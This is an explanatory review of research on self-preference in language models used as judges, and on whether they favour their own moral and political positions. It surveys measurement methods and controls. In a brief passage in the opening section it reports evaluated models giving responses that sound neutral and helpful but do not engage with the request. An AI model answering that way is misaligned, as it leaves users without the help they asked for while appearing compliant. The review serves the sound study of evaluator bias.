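# Do language models favour their own moral and political positions when they act as judges?

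## What the question is and why it is hard to test

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can act as judges by scoring a piece of text or picking the better of two. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and it has spread because human graders are slow and expensive. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes it as the dominant way of evaluating language models.

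Language models acting as judges often show self-preference, which means they rate their own text above text from other models or from people, even where human readers see no difference in quality. Much of the research on self-preference concerns news summaries and everyday chat answers, where wording and format may explain the whole effect. It is less clear whether self-preference extends to moral and political positions. For example, a model that has defended breaking a promise might then grade other arguments for breaking promises more generously.

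Developers already use language models to judge political text. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models for even-handedness, using thousands of prompts across hundreds of political stances. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the six models. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a subsample of 250 prompts as a check. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, and GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded neutral and helpful but did not engage with the request. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents the company's own automated test. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*.

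Those tests are benchmarks, which compare finished models. Models also act as judges during training. Their scores can serve as a reward signal that makes some outputs more likely than others, and a model can judge its own draft and then revise it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) describes a training method that uses judging in both ways. In the first phase, the model critiques and revises its own responses to follow a list of written principles. In the second, a model compares outputs, and its choices replace human feedback. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude also ranks possible responses, and that the company can use these rankings to train future versions.

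A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own model's output higher than the quality of that output warrants. Researchers often use human ratings to measure that quality. "Own" here means only that the same underlying model produced the output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) use "self" this way in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, without claiming that the model has any notion of itself.

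Researchers have suspected for a few years that self-preference extends beyond style. In the introduction to *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) warn that it could promote "specific ideologies or response styles intrinsic to the LLM evaluator", but they did not test this. Their experiments compared judges' choices with human choices on general chatbot conversations, without sorting the answers by moral or political stance. One of their examples shows how easily style and ideology can overlap. Asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 Turbo went straight to the list. Human raters preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. The disclaimer is a habit of wording, but it also reflects a policy about what an assistant should tell people about itself.

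### A promise and two essays

Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house and, on the way there, meets a stranger whose car has broken down. A user asks a model what the man should do, and it writes a short essay on why he should break the promise and help the stranger. Another model writes an essay on why he should keep the promise. The user then asks the first model to score both essays out of ten. It gives its own essay an eight and the other essay a six.

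An essay's position (or stance) is its answer to the moral or political question, here "break the promise" or "keep it". Its style is everything that can change while the position stays the same, such as wording, length, layout and tone. The two-point lead has five possible explanations, and several may be true at once.

A model may rank its own text first because the text is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, and in that case the ranking is correct. But quality is hard to separate from position, because a model may argue better for one side than for the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models in debates were more persuasive on the side that matched their prior beliefs. Yet when a judge compared the arguments in pairs, it rated the ones that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer, more relevant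 and better supported. A model's essay for its own position may therefore be better or worse than the one it would have written for the other side.

A judge may also favour its own text because the style is familiar. Wataoka and colleagues studied perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model's predictions. Most of the judges they could measure favoured low-perplexity text, and several did so more strongly than people. This happened whether or not the judge had written the text. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so this tendency alone could lead a judge to favour its own text. However, perplexity does not cleanly separate style from position, because a model also assigns a high probability to a conclusion it would have reached itself.

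An agreement effect occurs when a judge gives a text a higher score because it takes the position the judge would take, whoever wrote it. If the judge favours breaking the promise, a stranger's essay arguing for that would gain just as much. People show a similar tendency, which psychologists call myside bias. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* describes a line of studies in which people thought everyday arguments were better when the claims matched their own attitudes.

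An authorship effect occurs when a judge gives a text a higher score because it recognises the text as its own or is told that it is. Panickssery and colleagues added author labels to pairs of news summaries and then swapped the labels. On one of their two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preference after the swap, favouring whichever summary carried their own name. The other dataset showed no clear change.

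That leaves the commitment effect, in which an earlier answer makes a later one more likely to agree with it because the earlier one is visible in the conversation. If the user asks for scores straight after the moral question, the conversation still contains the model's advice to break the promise, and a low grade for the essay that defends breaking it would seem inconsistent with that advice.

An experimenter can try to tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. A third writer can reword both essays while keeping their arguments. The two models can write again, each for the opposite side. The experimenter can label the essays with their authors and then swap the labels, or can ask for the scores in a fresh conversation without the earlier answer. The table shows how each change should affect the lead of the judge's own essay if a single explanation accounts for the whole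 lead.

| Source of the lead | Reword both essays | Each model argues the other side | Exchange the author labels | Remove the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better quality | Stays | Goes to the better-argued essay | Stays | Stays |
| Familiar style | Shrinks or disappears | Stays with the judge's own essay | Stays | Stays |
| Agreement effect | Stays | Passes to the rival's essay | Stays | Stays |
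| Authorship effect | Shrinks if the judge went by wording, stays if it went by a label | Stays with the judge's own essay | Passes to the rival's essay | Stays, unless the earlier answer gave the author away |
| Commitment effect | Stays | Passes to the rival's essay | Stays | Disappears |

A judge may favour a position because it agrees with it, or because it gave that position as its own answer earlier and is sticking to it. These two explanations predict the same results as long as the judge can still see its earlier answer. A difference in quality can also look like agreement. If the case for helping a stranger is stronger than the opposing case, for example, it will score higher whichever writer argues it, so having the writers swap sides won't separate quality from agreement.

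Changing the side an essay takes, or its named author, usually changes other things that can affect how it is judged. An essay for the other side contains different reasons and examples, and an author's name may bring expectations about how well that author writes. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raise the same problem for experiments on people. Such experiments typically describe identical methods as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, or attribute identical information to a friendly or a hostile source. The three researchers argue that in both designs the switch alters other things that affect judgment besides the political motive.

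Models may also have a shared lean, meaning that most of them prefer the same position, whatever a particular model said before. If nearly every model would tell the man to stop for the stranger, a judge's preference for the essay in favour of stopping is no evidence that its own earlier answer influenced it. A test needs judges that disagree with one another, so that favouring their own positions can be distinguished from a shared lean.

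### How an earlier answer can reach a later score

A model's earlier position can influence its later judgment in three ways. First, the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to any input, produce both the moral answer and the score. Second, the earlier answer may still be in the conversation when the model judges the essays. Third, the model may see a cue about who wrote the text, such as a label or a remark from the user like "this one is yours".

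A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless a person or the software around the model puts the old text back in. In a fresh conversation with no cue about the author, only the weights connect the moral answer with the grade, so the word "earlier" is a little misleading. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model might on another occasion have advised the man to keep his promise. That advice would not have changed its grades in a fresh conversation. The answer and the grade are related because the same weights produce both, just as two readings from one faulty thermometer share its error.

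A fresh conversation can therefore reveal an agreement effect but not a commitment effect, which requires the earlier text to be in the conversation. It may not rule out an authorship effect, because the model might recognise its own writing even when the experimenter removes the names. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own unlabelled summaries from those written by two other models and by people with 73.5% accuracy.

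### When a preference for a position is a bias

Even if tests suggest that a model judge favours essays that agree with its own position, it may not be judging badly. A position here means only the answer a model tends to give, and favouring an essay with the same answer may simply be part of having that position. Whether this counts as bias depends on the standard the judge should apply, which the task sets.

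If a judge is told to grade only the quality of an argument, the argument's position should make no difference, and an agreement effect is an error. This is clearest in logic. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a test of belief bias, the tendency to judge a deduction by whether its conclusion is believable. Subjects assume that all the premises are true and decide whether the conclusion necessarily follows. Some items are valid but have an unbelievable conclusion, and others are invalid but have a believable one. A response counts as biased if the subject gets one of these items wrong but correctly answers a paired item in which logic and believability agree. The pairing separates the effect of believability from weakness at logic.

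A judge can grade wrongly by favouring its own position even when that position is correct. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models rate single sentences for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 7. "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" scored 6, and the opposite claim scored 1. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither sentence offers any argument. Similar gaps remained when the prompt told judges to rate the rhetoric regardless of agreement. Even if truth is itself persuasive, a bare assertion should not get a 6 under that instruction.

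When a judge is asked which answer is right, however, using its own moral position can be part of the task. One principle in Anthropic's 2023 constitution begins "Please choose the assistant response that's more ethical and moral", and a judge with no moral position could hardly follow it. If the model in the example receives this instruction and picks the essay that argues for helping the stranger, it has done what it was asked. Someone who thinks promises should bind more tightly may well be right to object to the model's view, but the model did not depart from its task by having one. Familiar wording or an author's name would still be a poor reason for the choice.

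Many requests fall between these two. Wataoka et al. and Panickssery et al. both asked their judges which text was of higher quality, which for a moral essay could mean the better argument or the better answer. Judges can differ over what counts as quality even when no moral question is at stake. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared judges' overall verdicts with their judgments of particular attributes, such as specificity and insight. Among 19 judges, those that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute judgments, against 91.9% for those that chose the same winner. On one question about home workouts, the judges split 8 to 11 over which response was better, although all 19 found the same response more specific. The judges seem to have weighed the same features differently. Two judges could likewise agree that one essay on the promise is more compassionate and the other more rigorous,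 but rank them in opposite orders.

Psychologists have not settled, even for people, whether it is biased to judge opposing arguments more harshly. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes two rival standards. Under the more permissive one, a person whose outlook rests on experience and argument can reasonably expect flaws in an opposing argument and examine it harder. The stricter one requires people to rate evidence the same way whether or not they like its conclusion. The permissive standard works only if the outlook has a sound origin, which is difficult to check for positions that a model acquired in training. Experiments can establish which standard a judge follows but not which one it should follow, so a study of judges has to state its standard in advance.

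What we call a judge's preference may matter less for training than its effect. Hutmacher and colleagues report the argument that uneven treatment of evidence harms public debate even if it is rational for each person. A judge whose rankings help train later models could cause a similar problem. A preference that is defensible in any single grade can recur across a whole training run and shift what the next model says. A position would be entrenched if it became more likely because the model had held it before, and lasted after the original cause had gone.

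## Measuring self-preference when there is no correct answer

To test whether a judge favours its own moral positions, a tester first needs to measure how much it favours its own text. Researchers have developed several such measures since 2024, mainly to separate favouritism from a correct preference for the better answer. They tried these measures on news summaries, everyday chat, mathematics and medicine, where quality can often be checked independently. Several of the measures fail without such a check, which is rarely available for moral questions.

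### Counting how often a judge picks its own text

The simplest measure is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own text. In the experiment on news summaries, Panickssery and colleagues showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 their own summaries beside summaries by another model or a person, and asked which was better. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 changed its choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. They therefore averaged each judge's confidence over both orders.

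They had no human ratings of quality for these pairs, but they could compare the judges with each other. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each write a summary and then judge both. If they agree about quality and GPT-4 assigns 60% to its own summary, GPT-3.5 should assign 40% to its own, for a total of 100%. The actual sums exceeded 100%, so at least one judge in each pair favoured its own summaries. This check needs no correct answer and would work on moral essays. However, the sum would also exceed 100% if each judge preferred the essay it agreed with.

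Panickssery and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. Both became more than 90% accurate after training on 500 articles, and across the trained models self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition. They took this as evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, but accepted that a correlation could not prove this.

The rate at which a model prefers its own answers mostly reflects how well it writes. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, and Qwen 3.8 27B in only 18.8%. But the panel as a whole also ranked Opus's answers best and Qwen's worst, so the gap does not by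 itself show that Opus favours its own answers more than Qwen does.

The researchers therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer. For each answer, they took the average rank given by the seven other judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. Opus ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, and Qwen ranked its own 0.32 places higher. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own the most, by 2.94 places.

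### People's choices as the yardstick

If people have judged the same texts, a tester can check whether a judge departs from them more when its own text is involved. Wataoka and colleagues turned this into a formula:

Bias = P(judge picks its own text, when people prefer that text) − P(judge picks the other text, when people prefer the other text)

Here P stands for probability. A judge scores 0 if it always agrees with people or flips a coin, and 1 if it always picks its own answer. In the study's chatbot conversations, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, or 94.5%. People preferred the other model's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118, or 42.5%. The difference between these rates gives GPT-4 a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight judges. Three judges had negative scores, which means they undervalued their own answers.

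Some of GPT-4's score could arise without favouritism. People preferred its answers about seven times as often as its rivals', so the few comparisons it lost probably include many close ones. Even a fair judge would disagree with people more often when the answers are close in quality.

Wataoka and colleagues attribute the bias to perplexity, because most judges favoured low-perplexity text regardless of who had written it. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability that a model assigns to each successive word or piece of a word in a text. If every piece has a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, and higher probabilities give a lower perplexity. They could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, so they could not test their explanation on it.

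Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar pattern among families of related models, such as Llama or Qwen. The average probabilities they report correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for text from the judge's own family and about 4 for text from other families. Adjusting for this difference cut the estimated advantage of same-family text by 61%. They did not conclude that familiarity causes 61% of the advantage, since something else might make a text both more predictable and better liked. On moral questions, the same adjustment could remove part of the effect of the judge agreeing with a text, as well as the effect of style, since perplexity reflects both.

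Researchers can also use human ratings in a regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences at once. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) treated a judge's score as the sum of its general leniency, a multiple of the human score, a bonus for its own text and a bonus for text from its model family, plus smaller terms. In their example, a judge multiplies the human score by 0.8 and adds 0.25 for its own text. If people give two answers 0.5 each, this judge gives the other model's answer 0.4 and its own 0.65. On 5,364 answers by nine models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, while Llama 3 8B gave its own a penalty.

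The regression assumes that people and judges share every systematic preference except the judge's preference for itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that if a judge likes long answers and people do not, the method can mistake this for self-preference or miss real self-preference. An agreement effect would cause the same error. Suppose the human raters think the man should keep his promise, and the judge thinks he should help the stranger. The judge will score its own essay higher than the humans do, and the regression will attribute the difference to authorship. The researchers left out overly subjective prompts, so their results do not show how large this error could be.

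More human raters would not solve the problem, because their average answer to a moral question is still a position. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) uses average answers to two international surveys as the ground truth for moral views on each topic in each country. That is a reasonable way to check whether a model's views match a population's, but a judge that disagrees with the average may be no more biased than one that agrees.

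### Answer keys, panels and matched pairs

Mathematics and programming provide a firmer standard. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested eleven judges on mathematics, factual questions and code, and focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. They called a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it was wrong.

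When the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer to mathematics questions, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both results can hold because the model seldom made mistakes. A strong judge's preference for its own answers may therefore be justified overall and still make it a poor judge when its own answer is wrong. A tester could not calculate either figure for the promise, because it has no answer key.

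For open-ended questions, researchers have used other models in place of an answer key. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for example, measures self-preference against the verdicts of three "gold judges", GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of them judges its own text, but they may all prefer the same moral answer. If so, their agreement on which essay is better may reflect only that shared preference. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that combining several judges and reporting how well they agree does not remove a bias they all share. In its data, model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour matched that model's description of itself in a way that human ratings of the same behaviour did not.

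In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared only answers of about equal quality, so they did not have to decide which was better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 everyday requests on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers recorded how often each model picked its own answer both times.

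They subtracted a baseline from this rate. To measure the baseline, they gave the judge equal pairs in which other models wrote both answers, named one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge picked the target in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, so its self-preference was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% and the target in 42.2%, so its self-preference was −0.229. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured other models and three had a self-preference close to zero.

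The baseline corrects for judges that follow the order of the answers, since such a judge rarely picks the same text twice when the order changes. Four of the nine judges with negative scores had baselines below 11%, so they seldom made consistent choices, which may explain much of their scores. Yang and colleagues also argue that the baseline removes a judge's general preferences for style. This seems doubtful, because the baseline's target is chosen arbitrarily from two texts by other models. A preference for some style will average out over many such pairs, but it will still favour the judge's own text if that text has the style.

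On moral questions, using scores to match the pairs could also make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose GPT-5 and Gemini both give an extra half point to essays in favour of helping the stranger. An essay for keeping the promise would then have to be half a point better argued to get the same score. An unbiased judge would prefer that essay, and if the judge had also written it, the judge would appear to favour its own work.

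### Allowing for an unsure judge

A judge may pick its own wrong answer simply because it cannot tell which answer is right. If it failed to solve a problem, it may be close to guessing when it compares two solutions, and it will sometimes guess in favour of its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a baseline to account for this. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, and found answers by other models that were also worse than the reference. The judge compared each of these weaker answers with the reference. If it was only unsure, it should choose another model's weaker answer about as often as its own.

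The correction can make a large difference. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own weaker answers a 46.8% chance of winning on average, only 7.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' weaker answers.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to four earlier sets of experiments, with a total of 37,448 comparisons. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, yet they report that 51% of the earlier results stayed statistically significant. Both can be true because a preference can shrink a great deal and still be too consistent to attribute to chance.

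The share of the preference that remained varied by task. It was about 1% on one set of mathematics problems and about a third on questions about common misconceptions. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, the preference reversed, and GPT-4 rated other models' weaker summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more likely to win than its own. This result is based on fewer than 170 summaries that GPT-5 had identified as weaker, but it casts doubt on the early finding that GPT-4 favours itself on this task.

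Uncertainty also differs from following the order of the texts. Suppose a judge picks one text with probability p each time, whatever the order. The chance that its choice changes when the order is swapped is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Awuni and colleagues found that the Gemma judge in their panel changed its choice in 78.8% of pairs, so uncertainty alone could not explain its behaviour. Like many researchers, they counted a changed choice as a tie. This stops order from favouring either side, but it also hides any real preference in those pairs, which could be a serious loss if moral essays are evenly matched.

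### Crossing every writer with every judge

A tester can avoid deciding which text is better by having every model judge every model's text. The results form a table, or matrix, with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. Its diagonal contains the cases in which a model judges its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, describes each cell with the formula:

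y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i=j] + e_ij

The data come from a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between a person's description of a product, research paper or film and a model's description of the same thing. The share of choices in which judge j picked writer i's text over the person's is y_ij. It is the sum of the overall average, μ; how much all judges liked writer i's text, a_i; how much judge j liked model-written text in general, b_j; and noise, e_ij. When the writer and the judge are the same model, the sum also includes γ, which measures self-preference.

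The estimate of γ is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of all the other cells. Every model appears equally often as a writer and as a judge in both groups, so a very good writer or a very lenient judge raises both averages by the same amount. Subtracting cancels these effects and leaves only γ and some noise.

For products, the diagonal cells, where judge and writer are the same model, averaged 0.788 and the other cells 0.775, a difference of 0.013. The difference was −0.010 for research papers and 0.054 for films. The pooled estimate was 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. Żatuchin also tried all 120 ways of pairing the five judges with the five writers as if each pair were one model, and 17 of them gave a pooled result at least as large as the real one. The data show no clear self-preference, although the study had only an 80% chance of detecting an effect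 of 0.034. Adding models would help more than adding trials.

The five models clearly shared a preference for GPT-4's product descriptions. Each picked them over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question of a shared preference bears on the company's business. The data and counts are public.

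Ansari and colleagues also had every model judge every other, and they found self-preference in all eight. Their models are newer, and their judges ranked long medical answers written by models, whereas the five older models always compared a model's text with a person's. Any of these differences might affect the results. Rankings also exaggerate self-preference a little. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes other answers down, so even an unbiased model can appear to favour its own answer because other judges have ranked that answer too low. This could account for part of the smallest effect, Qwen's 0.32 places, but hardly for the average of 1.22.

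Comparing a judge's support for different families' texts can confuse self-preference with text quality. Awuni and colleagues first compared each judge's support for its own family's texts with its support for other families' texts. Qwen appeared to favour its family by 16 percentage points and Yi by none, but this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's texts. They then compared the support each family's texts received from that family's judge with the support the same texts received from the other judges. On this measure, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, and all four families showed some preference, from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The judges never saw text they had written themselves, so the study measured preference for a model's family rather than for its own text.

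### When "my text" is also "what I think"

A matrix removes the effects of good writing and lenient judging, but it does not separate a judge's preference for its own writing from its preference for positions it agrees with. Żatuchin raises this problem about an earlier matrix. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave four models factual questions, each with two conflicting passages, one from Wikipedia and one written by a model. They measured which passage each model's answer followed, on a scale from −1 (always Wikipedia) to 1 (always the model-written passage).

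When only the Wikipedia passage led to the correct answer, the models still tended to follow the model-written one, usually most strongly when it was their own. Żatuchin calculates an average of 0.595 for a model's own passages and 0.447 for those of the other models, a difference of 0.148. This is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Żatuchin also argues that a model's own passage restates what the model already believes. A model that follows its own passage may therefore be favouring either its own text or the answer it would have given anyway, and the matrix cannot show which.

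Tan and colleagues had partly tested for this. They asked the models the same questions without any passages, and kept only the questions where the model's answer differed from the answers in both passages. The preference for model-written passages hardly changed. Their figures also allow a rough check on whether models prefer their own passages. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B followed their own passages more than each other's by about 0.13 before filtering and 0.12 after. So for these two models, agreement with the answer they give when asked directly does not seem to explain the difference. A model may still lean towards the answer in a passage it wrote, even if it answers differently when asked directly.

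On a moral question the overlap is likely to be closer, because a model asked what the man should do will normally write an essay for the position it favours. Suppose models A and B would help the stranger, while C and D would keep the promise. Every judge gives 7 out of 10 to essays it agrees with and 6 to the others, and none of them cares who wrote an essay. The scores in this invented example are:

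| Essay | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: help the stranger | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| B: help the stranger | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| C: keep the promise | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| D: keep the promise | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The diagonal averages 7 and the other cells average 6.33, so the formula gives a self-preference of 0.67. All of it comes from agreement, which a tester can discover by comparing the diagonal only with scores for other models' essays that take the same position. Those scores also average 7, so the apparent self-preference disappears. Żatuchin made a similar correction for models from the same developer by adding a separate term for them to the formula, and a term for shared position would correct for agreement here.

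### Which controls carry over to moral questions

The controls that carry over to moral questions are those that do not require anyone to decide which answer is right. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, show that such controls can matter even on a task with no correct answer. When their judges did not know who had made each selection, self-preference disappeared. A small bias against their own selections remained after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges.

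Crossed matrices can be used here if the models disagree and at least two of them hold each position. With only one model on each side, the only essays a judge agrees with are its own, so the comparison in the example is impossible. If all the models would help the stranger, a matrix can still show an authorship effect, because the judges' shared preference raises every cell equally, but not an agreement effect, because no judge reads an essay it disagrees with.

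For their uncertainty baseline, Roytburg and colleagues matched answers that were worse than the same reference. A tester cannot establish that one moral position is worse than another, but can match essays by position instead. Judge A would compare its own essay for helping the stranger with a reference essay for keeping the promise, and then compare B's essay for helping the stranger with the same reference. A's uncertainty about the question and its agreement with the position should affect both comparisons in much the same way.

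If A still votes for its own essay more often than for B's, that essay may be better. To check, judge B can make the same two comparisons. If A's essay is better, B should also vote for it more often, but if each judge favours its own text, B should vote more often for its own. This would still not show whether the judges recognised their own text or only preferred its wording. Testing that requires changing the style of the essays while keeping their positions the same.

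## Taking out style and seeing what preference remains

If a judge favours its own text only because of the style, the preference should vanish once both texts have the same style. Researchers can test this by rewriting the texts, but the test works only if the rewriting removes all of the style and changes nothing else. A light edit leaves most of the style in place, and a heavy one may alter the argument. Researchers have tried both kinds on everyday requests, computer programs and questions about stories. None of these tests involved a moral or political position, but one led the researchers to conclude that judges also favour answers they agree with.

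### Rewriting both answers

In an experiment in *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote pairs of answers to everyday requests, once in an "attractive" style and once in a "humorous" one. Each pair of answers came from a large and a small model of the same family, and both models judged the pair. The researchers measured bias as how often a judge picked its own answer minus how often the gold judges picked it. They left DeepSeek-V3 out of the gold judges this time because it had done the rewriting.

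The table gives each judge's bias in percentage points. "Instruct" marks the versions with further training, which makes them better at following instructions.

| Judge | Rival | Original answers | Attractive style | Humorous style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
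| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 4.8 | −3.5 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.6 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2.0 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 8.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

The eight judges' average bias fell from 6.5 points to 3.7 in the attractive style and 3.0 in the humorous one, but both versions of Qwen2.5 72B became more biased in the attractive style. The experiment used 500 requests, so chance alone could produce differences of two or three points.

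The largest drop, for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, probably has little to do with style. This judge picked its own answer about half the time throughout (49.5%, 49.8% and 48.6%), while the gold judges preferred its answer in 30.8% of the original pairs and 42.6% of the pairs in the attractive style. A judge choosing at random would have shown almost the same drop in bias, from 19.2 points to 7.4.

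The gold judges' verdicts also suggest that the rewriting affected quality. In three of the four pairs, the smaller model's answers came much closer in quality to the larger model's after DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten both. DeepSeek-V3 may have repaired some of the weaker answers, or the new style may have hidden what made the stronger ones better.

To check that rewriting had preserved the meaning, the researchers used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar content. They plotted the original and rewritten answers of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in two dimensions and found that the two sets overlapped heavily. This check is weak because the overlap does not show that each answer stayed close to its own rewritten version, and a text's numbers would hardly change if it lost one step of its argument. Essays for and against keeping a promise might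 also get similar numbers, because they discuss the same events.

Some bias remained in both styles, so the researchers suggest that the content of the answers may contribute to it. Traces of the original style could also explain it, because a rewritten answer usually keeps the order of its points and the space given to each. Ansari and colleagues think the self-preference they found in medical answers may similarly come from "shared style or preferred kinds of evidence". A preference for certain kinds of evidence would survive rewording, but it differs from a preference for a position. A judge might like essays that appeal to general rules, whichever side they take.

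*Beyond the Surface* also trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same set of chat conversations. Afterwards, Llama's bias against Qwen fell from 10.5 points to 2.1, and Qwen's bias against Llama fell from 2.1 to 1.1. Shared training data can make two models' opinions more similar as well as their wording, so either change could explain the result.

### Swapping two words

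Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, came closer to separating style from position. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles that average around 4,200 words. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 each chose one of four options and gave a short reason. The same five models then acted as judges, and for each question a judge saw the passage and two answers and had to pick the correct one.

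In this experiment, the chosen option is the closest thing to a position, and the style is in the wording of the reason. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer, and only decisions that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers.

The researchers focused on cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. The three larger models did much worse on these cases than on the rest. DeepSeek-V3 judged more accurately than Llama 4 Scout overall but less accurately on these cases. It also overrated its own answers, picking them in 73% of comparisons although they were correct in only 66%.

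Mahbub and Feng suspected that judges were recognising their own answers. In a separate conversation, they asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Judges tended to prefer the wrong answers that they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63. To disrupt this recognition, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, avoiding words that appeared in the question.

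After this small change, the judges recognised their own answers less often and picked the rival's correct answer more often. Mahbub and Feng found the same with four more judges, whose accuracy on these cases rose by three to seven percentage points. Kimi K2, for instance, chose the correct answer 28.8% of the time before the swap and 32.2% after it. But three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Replacing two words with synonyms leaves nearly all of a text's style intact, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining preference is due to style.

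The synonyms could have lowered self-preference by making the answers worse. To check, the researchers showed the same pairs to judges that had written neither answer, and those judges' preferences changed much less. They also hired 30 people to compare the original and altered answers in 500 examples, with five people rating each example. The raters found no difference in quality.

These checks make damage to the text an unlikely explanation, but they do not show that judges stopped recognising their own work. Mahbub and Feng chose synonyms because research on detecting machine-written text had found that small edits change a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it. An edited answer may therefore have been less familiar, and so less attractive, to the judge that wrote it, even if the judge never identified it as its own. The results for Mistral Small, one of the additional judges,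 fit this explanation better than a loss of recognition. Its accuracy improved the most, by 6.7 points, yet it identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time before the swap and 7.1% afterwards.

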